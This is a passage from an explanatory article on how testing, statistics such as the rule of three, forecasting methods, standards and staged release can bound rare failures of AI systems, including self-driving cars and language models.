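After an incident or near miss reveals a new kind of input, developers can search old recordings for similar cases, generate variations, retrain the system and test it on both new and old kinds of input. Speed matters most for faults that recur often. In the hypothetical fleet that makes 80,000 trips a day, a situation that occurs on one trip in 10,000 will come up about 240 times during a 30-day repair, while one that occurs on one trip in a million will come up two or three times. The operator can reduce these numbers by restricting the system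 until the repair is ready.

The drawback is that something has to go wrong first. If one encounter in 20 causes harm, there is a 95% chance that the first one is harmless, and it can serve as a warning if someone notices it. If every encounter causes harm, there is no warning before the first injury. Updates can also introduce faults, as when a routine software release made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses. Dietterich therefore regards design as a process that never finishes, in which the people and tools that built a system remain available to change it.

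## What testing can show about rare failures

After developers retrain a system on rare examples, they need to know whether it now fails rarely enough to use. If it passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that failed on more than 3/n of inputs would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The same arithmetic applies to kinds of input missing from a training set.

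The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article aimed particularly at surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 30 times without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 10%.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is three failures in 10,000 uses, which allows up to 3,000 failures in ten million uses. The true number may be much lower, but a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would still have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and it would then fail about 1,000 times in ten million uses. Developers would need 30 million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure in ten million uses. A single failure during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

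If the 10,000 tests are 100 variations on each of 100 scenes, and the system handles all variations on a scene the same way, there are effectively 100 tests and the bound is 3%. Tests that developers have used to find and fix faults are also no longer a random sample, so passing them after the fixes is weak evidence about new inputs.

The bound on the failure rate also holds only if the test inputs resemble those the system meets in use. In the school-bus example, a driving system that fails at every stop arm could pass 10,000 tests drawn from the whole city and then fail on the school route at a rate about 67 times the bound. The Good-Turing estimate depends on the same condition.

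### Test miles and deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate was no higher, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016).

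By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from just over 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July, but that is enough only if nobody has died. It would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

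Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If a car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would take about five billion miles of driving, by a rough calculation, to distinguish the difference from chance. At 50 million miles a quarter, that is 25 years.

The evidence on less severe outcomes is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even allowing for chance in the count of three, the reduction is very likely above 80%. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

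The same mileage gives much less information about any one rare situation. The table uses the rule of three, or an exact calculation where there are few encounters, for a car that has driven 271.3 million miles and handled the situation correctly every time.

| How often the situation occurs | Expected encounters | Failure rate still possible per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 27,130 | 0.01% |
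| Once in 1 million miles | 271 | 1.1% |
| Once in 10 million miles | 27 | 11% |
| Once in 100 million miles | About 3 | 63% |
| Not yet | 0 | 100% |

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company had driven relatively few miles, so it gives no evidence about the closed lanes that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The cities in the comparison also get little or no snow. Most of Waymo's analysis pools miles from every software version, which increases the sample but can hide a change between versions. One software release introduced the school-bus fault, so miles driven before that release could not have revealed it.

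### Making dangerous events more common in tests

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute much of the difficulty to the rarity of safety-critical events "in high-dimensional variable spaces". A traffic scene depends on the positions and speeds of many road users, the road layout, lighting and weather. Only a few combinations are dangerous, and most recorded miles contain none.

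One response is to make dangerous events more common in tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2023) trained virtual vehicles on real traffic data containing rare safety-critical events and used them to challenge self-driving cars on test tracks. They report that this can make testing thousands of times faster.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 ordinary miles and testers stage one every mile. Then 10,000 test miles contain as many cut-ins as 100 million ordinary miles. If the car handles them all, its failure rate is below about three in 10,000 cut-ins, or three in 100 million ordinary miles. The accuracy of the conversion to ordinary miles depends on the estimate of how often cut-ins happen, and the result doesn't cover events the testers never included.

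Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that kill people now, but human crashes can't reveal situations that people handle easily and a robotaxi doesn't, such as an officer's hand signals.

### Starting from an acceptable risk

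The number of tests a developer needs depends on how much risk is acceptable. According to Dietterich, safety engineers list the hazards in each scenario, estimate their likelihood and severity, and identify a socially acceptable risk before they design and validate the system to meet it. He contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where developers usually gather data from as many sources as possible, much of it collected for other purposes. That doesn't guarantee that the data cover the conditions of use or that the trained model will be safe enough.

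Dietterich's example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a freeway is one death in 100 million hours. At 60 miles per hour, this is about 65 times lower than the death rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating it through test driving alone would take 300 million hours without a death.

Dividing the risk among scenarios makes the task more manageable. Suppose a developer allows each of 100 scenarios an equal share of the risk, or one death in ten billion hours. If a scenario occurs once in 1,000 hours and one failure in 100 kills someone, the system can fail in no more than one of every 100,000 encounters. Showing that it meets this limit takes 300,000 tests of that scenario without a failure, which may be possible in simulation. A developer who starts with whatever data are available has no such target and can't tell which scenarios need more tests.

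Dietterich also proposes checking a model's behaviour between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, developers would find the largest value of

|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − αf(x₁) − (1 − α)f(x₂)|

for α between 0 and 1, where f is the model's output. Suppose a model brakes at 80% of full force when an obstacle is 20 metres away and at 40% when it is 30 metres away. At 25 metres, a straight line between the two gives 60%. If the model doesn't brake at all there, the check reveals a gap of 60 points without a new labelled example. Dietterich warns that existing methods for this calculation may not work for large models. The check also covers only the space between examples, so it offers no protection on inputs beyond them.

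### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three gives every clean test the same weight, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take this closeness into account. A language model can respond differently to the same query, so they estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows some unwanted behaviour.

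1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares. The score at S = 1/100,000 gives a forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

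The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries in a test have an elicitation probability, p, of at least 0.0045%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.67%. As the share falls to a tenth, −log p at the threshold halves from 10 to 5. If this pattern continues, it will be 2.5 for the riskiest one in 10,000 queries and 1.25 for the riskiest one in 100,000. These values correspond to elicitation probabilities of 8% and 29%, even though the test may not have produced a single bad response.

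Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

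The new method was better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability, though its forecasts were still off by a factor of about six on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. A developer could use these forecasts as a warning that a clean test is misleading, but they are too imprecise to certify that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

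The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak that works half the time, and one query in 10,000 then uses it. Among 100,000 queries, about ten will use it and about five will succeed. The old sample contains no such query, so a line through its ten highest scores can't predict these failures. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live queries. This would reduce the problem, but it couldn't predict failures from a jailbreak that nobody had used yet.

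### Standards and legal duties

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see a pedestrian in low sun. Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue, using targets they must justify themselves, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule of three can support part of that argument. If 10,000 representative hours of driving reveal no new hazard, new hazards probably appear at a rate below three per 10,000 hours.

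The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Under Article 10, the training, validation and test data must be relevant and representative. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional characteristics of the place of use. Hospital data from one country might therefore be inadequate for a system used in another. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies in its environment.

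Neither article sets a maximum failure rate or a number of tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage) under which regulators should presume that a provider meets the relevant data requirement if it trained and tested the system on data from the intended setting. This is a sensible safeguard against using data from the wrong place, but even a large set of records from the right hospital can lack a rare condition. The presumption doesn't extend to the duty of robustness, so a developer would still have to deal with such cases under Article 15.

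These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on July 8, 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. (Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, which has to take the Act's requirements into account.)

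A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates. So developers still lack an official technical standard for deciding how much data or testing is enough.

### Staged release

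The same arithmetic applies to clinical trials. Companies choose the size of a trial to show that a drug works, and *Rule of three* (2008) points out that such trials are too small to detect rare harms. Doctors and regulators therefore have to keep watching for them after approval. Developers of AI systems can do something similar by releasing a system in stages, first to a few users or in a few places, then more widely if it does well.

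Suppose a fault affects one use in a million, and developers need five days to notice a failure and withdraw the system. If they release it immediately for ten million uses a day, about 50 failures will occur before they withdraw it. If they start with 100,000 uses a day, the first failure will occur after ten days on average, followed by an average of only 0.5 more before withdrawal. The drawback of starting small is that it slows the introduction of a system that may be better than what it replaces.

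The increase from each stage to the next matters more than the size of the first stage. After n clean uses, the rule of three allows up to 30 failures in a next stage ten times as large, but only six in a stage twice as large. Going from 10,000 uses to ten million takes three tenfold steps or about ten doublings. Slower growth therefore limits how much harm can occur before the operator has evidence from the previous stage.

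The calculation depends on noticing every failure. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, n uses without a reported failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 30/n instead of 3/n. This is a serious limitation for a program that reads scans, because a missed cancer may be discovered only months later.

Results from one stage also apply to the next only if the two stages are similar. Driving in Phoenix gives little evidence about how a car will perform in snow, and volunteers in a trial of a language model may not behave like the attackers who arrive after a public release. An operator can treat each new city, road type or group of users as a new stage that starts small. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that regulation would have to adapt as evidence accumulated.

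Waymo argues against waiting for perfect technology. It cites a RAND study which found that releasing self-driving cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong if the cars are already safer, and the serious-injury figures support this for city streets. It is weaker for conditions where nobody has yet measured the risk, especially since pedestrians and road workers face that risk without having chosen to.

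Staged release is also a poor way to learn about a failure so severe that even one would be unacceptable, because developers need a warning before it happens. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries, which could show that a language model is getting close to a dangerous response before it gives one. Developers could then pause the release, but this would work only for behaviours they had already thought to measure.
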